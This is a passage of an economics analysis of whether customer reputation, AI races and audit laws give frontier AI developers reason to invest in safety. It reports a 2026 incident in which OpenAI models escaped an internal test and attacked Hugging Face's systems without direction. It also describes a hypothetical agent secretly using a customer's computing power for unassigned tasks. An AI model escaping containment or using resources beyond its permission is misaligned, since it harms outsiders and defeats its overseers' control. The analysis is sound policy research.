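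The simulated merchants also could not change their names. On a real platform, a merchant with a poor rating might close its account and open another. As in Friedman and Resnick's model, the penalty would then work only if newcomers started at a disadvantage.

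## Which parts of AI safety customers can reward

A host that secretly compresses a model cheats its own customers, who can leave once they find out. A frontier AI developer that skimps on safety may also harm people who have never bought anything from it and so cannot respond by leaving.

### Who suffers and who finds out

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that harm a firm's customers from accidents that harm outsiders. For example, an AI coding agent might introduce a bug that shuts down a customer's main system, while a model that escapes during its developer's testing might commit major cybercrimes against outsiders. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, expects market forces to do more to prevent accidents that harm customers, because customers will pay to avoid them.

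But some of the work that protects customers happens where they cannot see it. The safety of a frontier model therefore has three parts:

| Part of safety | Examples | Who suffers if it fails | How customers find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers experience | Reliability, data leaks | Mostly the customer | By using the model, or soon afterwards |
| What customers take on trust | Hidden misbehaviour, the quality of internal testing | Customers and outsiders | From an audit, a leak or an accident |
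| What falls on outsiders | Misuse by other people, large accidents | Mostly people who bought nothing | From the news, if at all |

Customers react to what they experience. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in adoption among businesses that pay their bills through Ramp, an American payments company. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026), Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian counted complaints about outages and declining quality among the threats to Anthropic's lead.

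Customers find it harder to reward developers for preventing hidden misbehaviour. An AI agent might, for example, secretly use a customer's computing power for unassigned tasks. The customer would pay to prevent this, at least to avoid the extra bill, and a developer that prevents it may also make its more capable models less dangerous to everyone else. Customers who pay to avoid a fault also protect outsiders whenever that fault harms both. However, customers often cannot tell from a product how thoroughly it was tested. If one developer tests a model for three months and another for a week, and neither model misbehaves that year, customers have no reason to prefer either developer.

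### When customers would choose the unsafe model

Suppose the two units in the running example work equally well, but the low-quality one is unsafe and causes harm that averages 6, of which the customer bears only a tenth. The safe unit is worth 10 to the customer and the unsafe one 9.40. If sellers charge what each unit costs to make, the safe unit costs 2 more but is worth only 0.60 more to the customer. Every selfish customer would choose the unsafe unit, even if both units carried truthful labels.

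At best, reputation gives customers what they would choose if they could see the quality, so it cannot help here. With the premium at 0.22, safety adds 2.22 to the price. Customers will pay this only if they bear at least 37 percent of the harm or care enough about the people who bear the rest. A customer who bears a tenth of the harm would have to give harm to strangers about 30 percent of the weight he gives the same harm to himself.

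Some customers may care enough about harm to others to switch to a safer developer, but switching makes a large accident less likely only if enough customers do it for the developer to change its behaviour. One customer can't prevent the accident just by refusing to use the model, because it can happen before anyone has paid for access, as in Trout's example.

Rewarding whichever developer is safest could also discourage cooperation. A developer that discovers a better way to control its models would reduce the danger most by telling its rivals. But once they had copied it, the developer would have no safety advantage for customers to pay for.

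Customers might still value safety measures that protect outsiders if they fear losing their supplier. A serious accident could bankrupt a developer or lead a government to shut it down. A model can also become unavailable without an accident. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* mentions that the American government briefly blocked the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

A second supplier is the cheapest protection against such an interruption. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that 81 percent of the 100 large companies surveyed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used three or more model families. Companies that can switch at short notice have little reason to pay extra for a supplier that is less likely to cause a disaster.

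The harm from an accident could also far exceed what a developer has to lose. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that the company may be unable to insure against damages from a catastrophic incident.

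Some customers even dislike the measures that protect outsiders, like drivers who look for a lenient emissions tester. After clashing with Anthropic over restrictions on military use of its Claude models, the United States Department of War said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026).

A precaution can also inconvenience customers who mean no harm. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, tried to analyse an attack on its systems in July 2026, commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open model instead (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*).

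### What skimping saves and what a developer could lose

To apply the formula for the quality-assuring price to AI, we need to know how much a developer saves by skimping on safety. Safety work takes staff and computing power, but the delay it causes may cost more than either. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for its existing models was growing quickly.

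A developer would lose more than its profits if customers left. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's operating income in the second quarter of 2026 at $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion, a margin of about 8 percent. But the company cannot recover what it has already spent on training models, and in Allen's model, only the costs a seller could still avoid reduce its incentive to stay honest.

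Anthropic has also signed agreements for computing power, chips and data centres worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a count cited by The Indian Express. Some are conditional, but a developer that lost its customers could still face enormous bills. In this respect the agreements resemble Klein and Leffler's expensive sign, but they are weaker collateral because other companies would probably buy the unused computing power, while a sign with one company's name on it has little value to others.

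Trout notes that when safety research is a fixed cost, paid before a firm sells anything, more competition discourages it because each firm has fewer sales from which to recover the cost. Suppose a project in the running example costs 0.10 a period and lets a seller charge 0.30 more per unit. A seller with a third of the market would just break even. Each of four equal sellers would earn only 0.075 more, so none would pay for the project alone, even though together they would earn three times its cost.

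Competition can lead sellers to spend too much on safety precautions that customers notice. Trout cites models in which this happens among sellers of very similar products, because each hopes to take customers from the others. AI developers might compete this way on reliability, but are less likely to on tests that customers never see.

### How a race shortens the horizon

The discount factor δ includes the chance that the market ends. A race between developers adds the risk that a rival's breakthrough ends one developer's business. If this risk is 30 percent per period, δ in the running example falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

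If the detection probability, d, is 20 percent, the premium needed to keep a developer honest rises from 1.11 to 5.87, but customers will pay at most 4.

| Chance per period that a rival's breakthrough ends the business | δ | Premium needed if d is 20% | Lowest d at which a premium of 4 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 1.11 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.35 | 11.7% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 3.89 | 19.4% |
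| 30% | 0.63 | 5.87 | 29.4% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 12.22 | 61.1% |

With detection at 20 percent, reputation fails once the chance of a breakthrough exceeds about 21 percent. If that chance is 30 percent, raising detection to 30 percent would be enough to compensate. The result depends somewhat on how often customers can react. If the periods in the table are years and customers can leave in any month, the premium at a 30 percent yearly chance of a breakthrough falls from 5.87 to 4.26, which is still too high.

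Nobody knows how likely such a breakthrough is, but a developer acts on its own expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. A company that believes this has less reason to protect its long-term reputation, even if the belief is wrong.

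The calculation leaves out the prospect of winning the AI race. A developer that expects to come first may have an enormous future business to protect, which would make it more careful. But if cutting safety work also helps it to come first, it gains more from cheating than the saving of 2. Formal models of AI races compare these effects.

### A concentrated market with falling prices

Colluding sellers in the running example can charge 10 and earn 6 on each unit, so they could afford a premium of 5.87. Frontier AI has few large sellers. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on access to models for their own software, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. The squares of these shares sum to 0.41, about the same concentration as 2.5 equal sellers. A year earlier the shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent, equivalent to about 3.5 equal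 sellers.

Menlo invests in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had 56 percent of large companies' spending on models. The companies it surveyed expected OpenAI's share to be 53 percent in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18 percent each. The two investors disagree about who is ahead, perhaps because they asked different companies about different kinds of spending. Their figures are closer on concentration, since the expected shares in the Andreessen Horowitz survey are as concentrated as a market with about 2.9 equal sellers.

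The small number of sellers has not made their positions secure. Anthropic took the lead among Ramp's customers in April 2026 and still had it in October, but Kharazian says that newcomers in this industry can displace a leader within months. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the share of businesses paying Elon Musk's SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3 percent.

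Customers are also free to leave. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* says that many businesses pay for several models and that contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic bind them very little.

Open models limit what the leaders can charge. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, says the industry widely sees open models as three to six months behind the best closed ones. Menlo Ventures estimates that they account for 19 percent of usage, up from 11 percent a year earlier, but only 4 percent of spending. In the running example, colluding sellers can charge more than 8 only if nobody else offers the cheap low-quality unit. Any host can offer an open model, and users can sometimes remove its safeguards.

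Prices do not suggest collusion either. Kharazian reports that the average price per token fell by 21 percent in a month. Lower costs or customers choosing cheaper models may explain part of that fall, so it does not prove that margins are shrinking. Still, the market seems to have the concentration that Dana and Fong's result requires, but not the stable high prices. That leaves Trout's less favourable finding, that reputation does less for product safety as competition increases.

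### The July breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's systems without any OpenAI employee directing them. The incident closely resembled the accident Trout had used as an example the year before. The victim was another company, and customers have least reason to reward a developer for preventing harm to third parties.

It also shows how uncertain detection can be. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) dates the escape to between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reportedly did not know about it until Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July, and confirmed its part on 21 July. Ten days is quick for a rare disaster, but Hugging Face had the skill to investigate and was willing to publish its findings. A hospital or a small shop might not have investigated or published anything. We cannot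 infer from one detected breach how many others go unnoticed.

OpenAI's customers did not leave in large numbers. The table shows the share of Ramp's businesses that paid each developer. The August figures are the September ones minus the monthly changes that Ramp reported.

| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | about 43.6% | about 39.5% |
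| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

In August, the first full month after OpenAI confirmed the breach, the share of businesses paying OpenAI appears to have fallen by 0.2 points, while the share paying for any AI rose by 0.4. Customers may have been mildly punishing OpenAI, but ordinary variation or a revision of the data could also explain the drop. OpenAI had also grown more slowly than the market in July, when most customers had little time to react. By September its share had more than recovered.

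A survey from August also found OpenAI in a strong position. Of 162 large organizations that named their main platform for building AI agents, 33 percent chose OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). These answers describe what the organizations were using a few weeks after the breach, so they cannot show how many more might have chosen OpenAI if the breach had not happened.

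Anthropic also had trouble. According to ITPro, both companies have admitted that rogue agents did more than the companies first thought. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, so quarterly growth slowed from 145 to 45 percent. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to models weaker than its rivals', customers' objections to how long Anthropic keeps their data, and perhaps the season. If Anthropic keeps the data to catch misuse, those customers are objecting to a burden they bear for other people's protection.

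A developer's revenue can grow even while damage to its reputation reduces its sales. If an incident leaves its sales a tenth lower than they would have been, a developer that would have grown by 45 percent in a quarter still grows by about 31 percent. To measure the damage, we would need to estimate what its revenue would otherwise have been, as Bai and colleagues did for Chinese dairy exporters.

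Counting customers can also hide lost business. A business that moves half its work from OpenAI to a rival still counts as an OpenAI customer in Ramp's data. Among Ramp's customers, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, so the decisions of a few could matter more than customer counts suggest. Large buyers can also act quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue and that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models.

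Even customers who thought less of OpenAI may have seen no better alternative. In Hörner's model, buyers leave a firm after a failure because a rival at the same price has never failed. The threat of losing buyers is much weaker when the leading rival has also had incidents. Some customers may also not have minded, since outsiders suffered the harm.

Economists often measure the damage from bad news with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price around the news with the change in the rest of the market. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in July. Prediction markets offer a rough substitute, and Mowshowitz uses them to estimate that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4 percent on the news of its third-quarter revenue. A more direct test of the July breach's effect would compare how businesses that were paying both developers in June divided their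 spending before and after the breach.

### A promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it changed the pledge to make pausing depend on its rivals. Customers could hardly check the quality that the original pledge promised, and most of the benefit would have gone to outsiders.

The case for the change resembles the honest seller's problem in the one-period market. A developer that pauses alone loses sales and may fall behind its competitors. If four developers are equally likely to cause a large accident, the pause removes at most a quarter of the danger, and less if the others speed up to win its customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reasons similarly about slowing frontier development. The company will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but it thinks a wider slowdown is useful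 only if the whole industry joins in.

A conditional promise may also be more believable than an unconditional one. An unconditional promise protects no one if everyone expects the developer to abandon it under pressure. A developer might keep a promise to pause whenever its rivals do, and if every developer made that promise, they could all pause together.

Developers could also end up waiting for one another, each willing to pause if the others did but none willing to go first. Making the promise depend on rivals also makes it harder to check, because an outsider has to judge the state of the race as well as the developer's safeguards. The developer has an interest in judging the race to be close. If a close race excuses it from the promise, the promise offers the least protection when the temptation to skimp on safety is strongest.

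Mowshowitz criticizes the filing for playing down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The delayed training run is some evidence that the company still makes them. Revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the change, so customers did not obviously punish it, but for the reasons above the change may still have hurt Anthropic.

Anthropic also relies on its legal structure to limit the pressure for profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, while the founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

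In reputation theory's terms, the structure is an attempt to make the company a commitment type, which behaves in a set way even when that is unprofitable. It could protect outsiders when customers give the company no reason to. But the documents show only who has the power to accept a loss for safety. Mowshowitz doubts the trust would use its power this way, because it looks to him like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

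### When one developer's accident harms the others

The public may blame the whole industry for an accident at one company. Trout warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 American nuclear accident, would damage every developer's reputation.

This possibility gives the industry as a whole more reason to be careful, but it can give each company less reason. A careful developer might still lose its business because of a rival's accident, and that risk makes its future profits count for less, just as the risk of a rival's breakthrough would. If the risk of a rival's accident adds a 10 percent chance per period that the business ends, the premium needed when the chance of detection is 20 percent rises from 1.11 to 2.35.

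After the July breach, companies that had nothing to do with it had to defend themselves. The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed, but people feared that open-weight models would soon be able to do the same. Perrigo reports that many AI companies signed an open letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI signed the letter after it was first published, and Anthropic did not sign it.

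Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. According to Jacobs, he treated the breach as a problem for the whole field and asked OpenAI to publish full records of what its models had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for defensive research. Some security researchers thought the cause was just a badly configured test. If they are right, blaming the whole field spares OpenAI some of the loss that should have made it more careful.

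Business customers do not seem to have turned against AI in general. The share of businesses using Ramp that pay for any AI rose in August, September and October, when it reached 56.8 percent. So far, the shared damage appears more political than commercial.

AI developers that share a reputation also have a reason to watch one another, as the craftsmen of Fez did. The guilds in Fez could drive out a cheat, but an AI developer worried that a rival is careless can only offer the rival better safety methods or criticize it in public.

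## What models of AI competition say about safety

A developer that spends longer on safety may lose some customers to a faster rival. It may also lose a race to build the first transformative AI system. The first formal models of AI competition were about that race.

### A prize for the first

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, n teams compete to build the system. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the probability that it avoids a disaster if it wins. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins.

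If everyone knows the teams' capabilities and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the leading team can't choose a safety level (its chance of avoiding disaster) higher than its lead without risking defeat. For example, if it is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up and chooses a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up can win by choosing anything below 0.1. If the capabilities of n teams are random numbers between 0 and 1, the lead averages 1/(n + 1). A lone team would take every precaution, but the chance of avoiding disaster is 33 percent with two teams, 17 percent with five and 9 percent with ten.

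Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and cares little who wins. With more teams, the winner is usually more capable, so it can take more precautions and still win. If losing to a safe rival is only 5 percent worse than winning safely, the average chance of avoiding disaster rises from 63 percent with two teams to 69 percent with five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. The reward comes from being first, not from customers who judge safety, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, whoever causes it.

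Their main result is that splitting the industry's resources among more firms increases both total speed and the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives. A simple contest shows why. Suppose each firm divides its budget between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the share of its budget spent on safety. A catastrophe wipes out the prize. Two equal firms would each spend a third of their budgets on speed, four would spend 43 percent and ten would spend 47 percent. Spending 1 percent more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5 percent if it has one rival, but by 0.9 percent if it has nine, because its own spending is then a smaller part of the total.

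Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect a net loss from achieving AGI. Suppose the firm that builds AGI has a 50 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 15. Its expected payoff is 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. A firm that drops out while its rival continues expects to lose 7.5, but a firm that stays in with an even chance of winning expects to lose 5. Both firms therefore race, though both would be better off if neither did. Dziuda likewise argues in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hurt it even if it had stayed out.

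Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. This is presumably because those firms expect to gain from AGI and, like sellers who earn Klein and Leffler's premium, have a profit to protect.

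The effect of additional rivals depends on how the contest works. An earlier working paper by one of the three economists, Polborn (2025), begins with the American and German nuclear programmes of 1942. In its model, danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. Perhaps a player with many rivals has too small a chance of winning to accept the same risk of disaster. Going from one competitor to two is dangerous in both models, but the models differ on the effect of going from two to ten.

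### Releasing a model before testing it

Developers can also race to release a product they have already built. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study two developers, each of which can release its model immediately or spend a period testing it first. Nobody knows at the start whether either model is safe. Testing catches some unsafe models, but only the developer sees the result. Once a model is released, everyone learns whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe and its developer withdraws it. The developer pays for part of the harm and society bears the rest.

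Suppose each model has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, and testing would reveal for certain whether it is. A safe model earns a lone developer 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs it 1. Releasing without testing would lower its expected profit by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so it tests first.

A second developer can change this decision, because whoever releases a safe model first keeps more than half the market when the other developer enters. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage, including that early users supply data that improve the product and may later find it hard to switch. A head start is valuable only if both models are safe, since otherwise the developers would not share the market. If the two models' risks have a correlation of 0.5, both are safe 33 percent of the time.

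| Share of the market the first developer keeps | Expected gain from a head start | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | Both test first |
| 75% | 0.08 | Either both test first or both release at once |
| 90% | 0.13 | Both release at once |

A developer that releases alone expects to lose 0.10 in the first period. If its rival releases too, it expects to lose only 0.05, because it has half as many customers and pays half as much for any harm. With a market share of 75 percent, the gain from a head start is between 0.05 and 0.10, so each developer releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this the fear of missing out. Both developers would earn more if they both waited.

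Developers are more likely to release prematurely when their models are similar. If the risks were perfectly correlated, both models would be safe 45 percent of the time. At a market share of 75 percent, the gain from a head start would then be 0.11, enough to make both developers release immediately, whatever each expected the other to do.

A rival can also make a developer wait. If two models are alike and tests are unreliable, each developer can learn more by watching what happens to the other's model. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that both models are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. Tests catch 75 percent of unsafe models, and the first developer to release keeps 60 percent of the market. A developer that releases alone expects to earn 0.04 over two periods, while the one that watches expects to earn 0.16. If both wait and test, each expects to earn about 0.07. Neither wants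 to release first, even though together they would earn 0.20 if one did and 0.14 if both waited.

Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but entry is insufficient only from the developers' point of view. The first developer to enter would find out whether its model causes a catastrophe by exposing the public to the model. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, society is usually better off if both developers wait.

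Removing the competitor would not make the remaining developer careful about harm to others. Suppose customers gain as much from a safe model as its developer earns, and a catastrophe costs society ten times what the developer has to pay. Even with perfect tests available, a lone developer would release its model untested if the chance that it was unsafe was below 50 percent, although testing first would be better for society if that chance was above 17 percent.

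The model compares one developer with two, so it cannot show the effect of adding a third. In the main version, the two developers split the profit a single seller would earn and do not cut prices to win customers.

### Businesses that build on someone else's model

Many customers of AI developers are businesses that use a model to serve their own customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Tsoy gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The model's supplier first chooses how much to invest in its safety. It then bargains over a fee with each agency, which knows how much safety work the supplier has done. Each agency can add more safety training before deciding how much to sell.

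Accidents cost the agencies money through penalties and damage to their reputations. By assumption, the supplier faces neither, so it invests in safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

Tsoy considers everyday errors such as toxic language, not catastrophes. Tsoy also takes the cost of each accident as given, whereas Klein and Leffler derive such costs from lost sales. The model therefore shows how businesses respond if accidents already cost them money, but not whether the agencies' customers would notice poor safety and leave. The model's main welfare measure also leaves out the harm that accidents do to those customers.

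Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. But competition also reduces each agency's sales, which makes preventing accidents less worthwhile. Suppose the agencies offer moderately similar services, and doubling the amount of safety data halves the cost of accidents. With five agencies, each aims for 53 percent more safety data than would be best for the industry, but 17 percent less than it would if there were only two.

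The supplier, by contrast, has more incentive to work on safety when there are more agencies, because the same work benefits all of them and so earns it more. When there are few agencies, overall safety depends mainly on their own safety work and falls as more enter. When there are many, the supplier may do so much that the agencies stop adding their own training, and safety then rises as more enter. Dana and Fong's upside-down U has the opposite shape, but it shows the effect of the number of competing sellers of a product, whereas Tsoy's main model has only one AI supplier and varies the number of businesses that use its model.

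Even with many agencies, the supplier may do too little on safety because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it gets half the benefit through a subscription fee and needs four times as much safety data to double the data's usefulness to the agencies. As long as the agencies still add training of their own, the supplier chooses a quarter of the safety level that would maximize the industry's profit. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately and pays only for its own benefit.

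The assumption that the supplier has no reputation to lose is more realistic for a travel agency's chatbot than for the July breach, which people blamed on OpenAI by name. But the assumption may matter less than it seems, since Tsoy finds similar results when the supplier is liable for accidents.

### Users who cannot understand a certificate

*AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint by Zhang, Li and Bao that has not been peer-reviewed, focuses on the problem of hidden quality. Two providers each choose between a reliable model and a less reliable one that is cheaper and faster. A provider with a reliable model can then pay for a truthful certificate, such as an outside audit, before both providers set their prices. Users can see the price and the speed, but only some of them understand the certificate. Users bear the losses from errors, although in one version the provider is liable for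 part of them.

The running example shows how this can keep reliable models off the market. High quality is worth 6 more to a user than low quality and costs 2 more to supply. If only a fifth of users understand the certificate, the average user will pay 1.20 more for high quality, so neither provider offers it. Offering high quality would become worthwhile only if more than a third of users understood the certificate. The share would have to be higher if the reliable model was slower or expensive to develop.

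Zhang, Li and Bao define a quality trap as a situation in which both providers sell the less reliable model even though society would gain if one of them switched. It happens when developing a reliable model costs more than a provider could earn back but less than the model is worth to society. The providers would not gain by improving together either, because neither would stand out and each would be worse off by the cost of development.

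The trap may be easier to escape than it is in the model. The fifth of users who understand the certificate would pay up to 6 more, so a provider might do well by selling a reliable AI model only to them. A hospital or bank with its own testing team could be such a customer. The economic model rules this out because it averages all users' views of quality.

The model always has two providers, so it has no result on adding a third, but it does allow the two to become closer substitutes. If we ignore certification, its formulas imply that closer substitution strengthens the incentive to develop a reliable AI model, because a provider with a small advantage then wins more customers. This holds only if users already think the better AI model is worth its extra cost and inconvenience. Closer competition does not help if users cannot see the advantage.

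The providers compete only once, so they have no future sales to protect. Zhang, Li and Bao argue that repeated use would not solve the problem if users could not recognize errors. In the reputation model, this corresponds to a low detection probability.

### Why concentration can work in opposite directions

A developer in a race is less likely to win if it is cautious, but a developer whose customers buy repeatedly loses future sales if it is careless. Both effects depend on the number of developers, so the same change in that number can discourage safety in a race and encourage it among sellers who depend on repeat business.

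| Change in the market | When the prize goes to the first | When the reward is repeat business |
|---|---|---|
| One developer becomes two | Less safe. In the 2016 model's example, the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 100 to 33 percent | Can be safer. In the running example, the lowest δ that sustains quality falls from 0.33 to 0.25 if the two collude |
| Two developers become ten | Less safe in the 2016 example, where the chance falls to 9 percent, but Polborn finds less recklessness | Less safe if high prices depend on collusion. The lowest δ rises to 0.30 |
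| A weaker developer catches up with the leader | Less safe, because the leader can afford less caution | Safer, because customers have a better alternative |
| Future sales become more profitable | Less safe if being first secures those sales | Safer, because a careless developer would lose them |

A merger between the two leading developers could therefore slow a race while leaving customers with less power over the merged company. Repeat business probably has more influence than the race on faults that customers notice within weeks, such as data leaks, but less influence on testing that customers cannot see, especially if that testing would delay a major new model by months.

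Rivals also affect how long a developer expects to keep its customers. Suppose that each period has a 30 percent chance of a breakthrough that puts every developer but one out of business, and that each developer is equally likely to make it. A given developer's chance of losing its business each period is then 15 percent with two developers, 20 percent with three and 22.5 percent with four. With an underlying δ of 0.9 and a detection probability of 20 percent, the premiums needed in the running example are 3.07, 3.89 and 4.34. Customers will pay a premium of at most 4, so reputation works with two or three developers but fails with four. This assumes that extra developers do not make a breakthrough more likely. If they did, reputation could fail with fewer developers.

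Long-term profits can also restrain a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that see each other's progress and choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

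Suppose two equal firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race at full speed, and by 5 percent if both slow to the pace of safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better by slowing down once that risk exceeds 5 percent a year, but they may still race. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend just on the current state of the race. At intermediate risk, racing and slowing down are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high, slowing down is the only equilibrium.

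Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that speeds up in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy weakens restraint much as a low chance of detection by customers weakens reputation, but here the firm's rival has to detect the cheating.

### The missing combination

None of these six models combines the three features needed to work out how many frontier AI developers would be best for safety: repeated price competition, safety that buyers cannot see, and a number of developers that can change.

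| Model | Repeated price competition | Safety hidden from buyers | Number of AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the Precipice* | No | No buyers | Varies |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No | Reward does not depend on buyers | Varies |
| Choi and colleagues | No, two periods without price cuts | Unknown to everyone before testing or release | One or two |
| Tsoy | No, one round | No, business customers know the supplier's investment | One |
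| Zhang, Li and Bao | No, one round of price setting | Yes, from users who do not understand certificates | Two |
| Fudenberg and Koh | No, the firms interact repeatedly but set no prices | Reward does not depend on buyers | Two |

We cannot simply combine the results of the race and reputation models, because a race may weaken the threat of a price war that deters Dana and Fong's colluding sellers from cutting quality. A developer that wins the race by skimping on safety may be too far ahead for a price war to hurt it.

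Suppose two colluding sellers in the running example charge 10 and δ is 0.9. Each earns 3 a period, and its later profits are worth 27 today. A seller that skimps on quality saves 1 now, since it supplies half the market, but loses its later profits in the price war that follows. Normally, then, skimping loses money. But if it also gives the seller a 10 percent chance of winning the race before the price war starts, it pays whenever winning is worth more than 260, about ten times the profits at risk.

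## Audits, liability and agreements among rivals

When repeat business fails to keep sellers careful, governments can punish cheating or make it easier to detect, and sellers can agree to compete less fiercely. Each changes one quantity in the condition for honesty, so we can compare the remedies in the running example.

Penalties add a quantity of their own. Suppose a seller whose cheating comes to light must pay L per unit as well as losing its customers. Cheating still saves c_H − c_L, but with probability d it now costs the seller both its future profit and the penalty, so honesty pays if

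d(δ(p − c_H)/(1 − δ) + L) ≥ c_H − c_L.

The premium needed is therefore

((1 − δ)/δ)((c_H − c_L)/d − L).

With δ at 0.9 and a detection probability of 5 percent, this is 4.44 without a penalty, more than the 4 that buyers will pay. A penalty of 4 would be just enough for reputation to work again.

| Remedy | Quantity it changes | Example | Premium needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 4.44 |
| Audits | Detection probability | From 5% to 20% | 1.11 |
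| Liability | Penalty per unit | From 0 to 10 | 3.33 |
| Safety standards | Cost of the worst product the rules allow | From 2 to 3 | 2.22 |
| A slower race | Discount factor | From 0.90 to 0.95 | 2.11 |
| An agreement on price | Highest price sellers can charge | From 8 to 10 | 4.44, which sellers can now collect |

The sizes of these changes are arbitrary, so the table does not rank the remedies, but it does suggest combining them. If detection is 20 percent and the penalty is 10, a seller who cheats pays an average penalty of 2. This cancels the saving from cheating, so an honest seller needs no premium. Audits without penalties cannot achieve this, because a seller needs a premium of 0.22 even when buyers detect all cheating. The difference matters if Kranton is right that rivals may undercut the premium.

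### What the audit laws of 2026 require

An audit doesn't have to be very good to help, as long as customers hear about some of its findings. If accidents alone reveal neglect in 5 percent of periods, an audit that independently reveals it in 16 percent raises the total to 20 percent. An auditor that noticed half of all neglect would reach that 16 percent even if customers heard about only a third of its findings.

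Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. The audit requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

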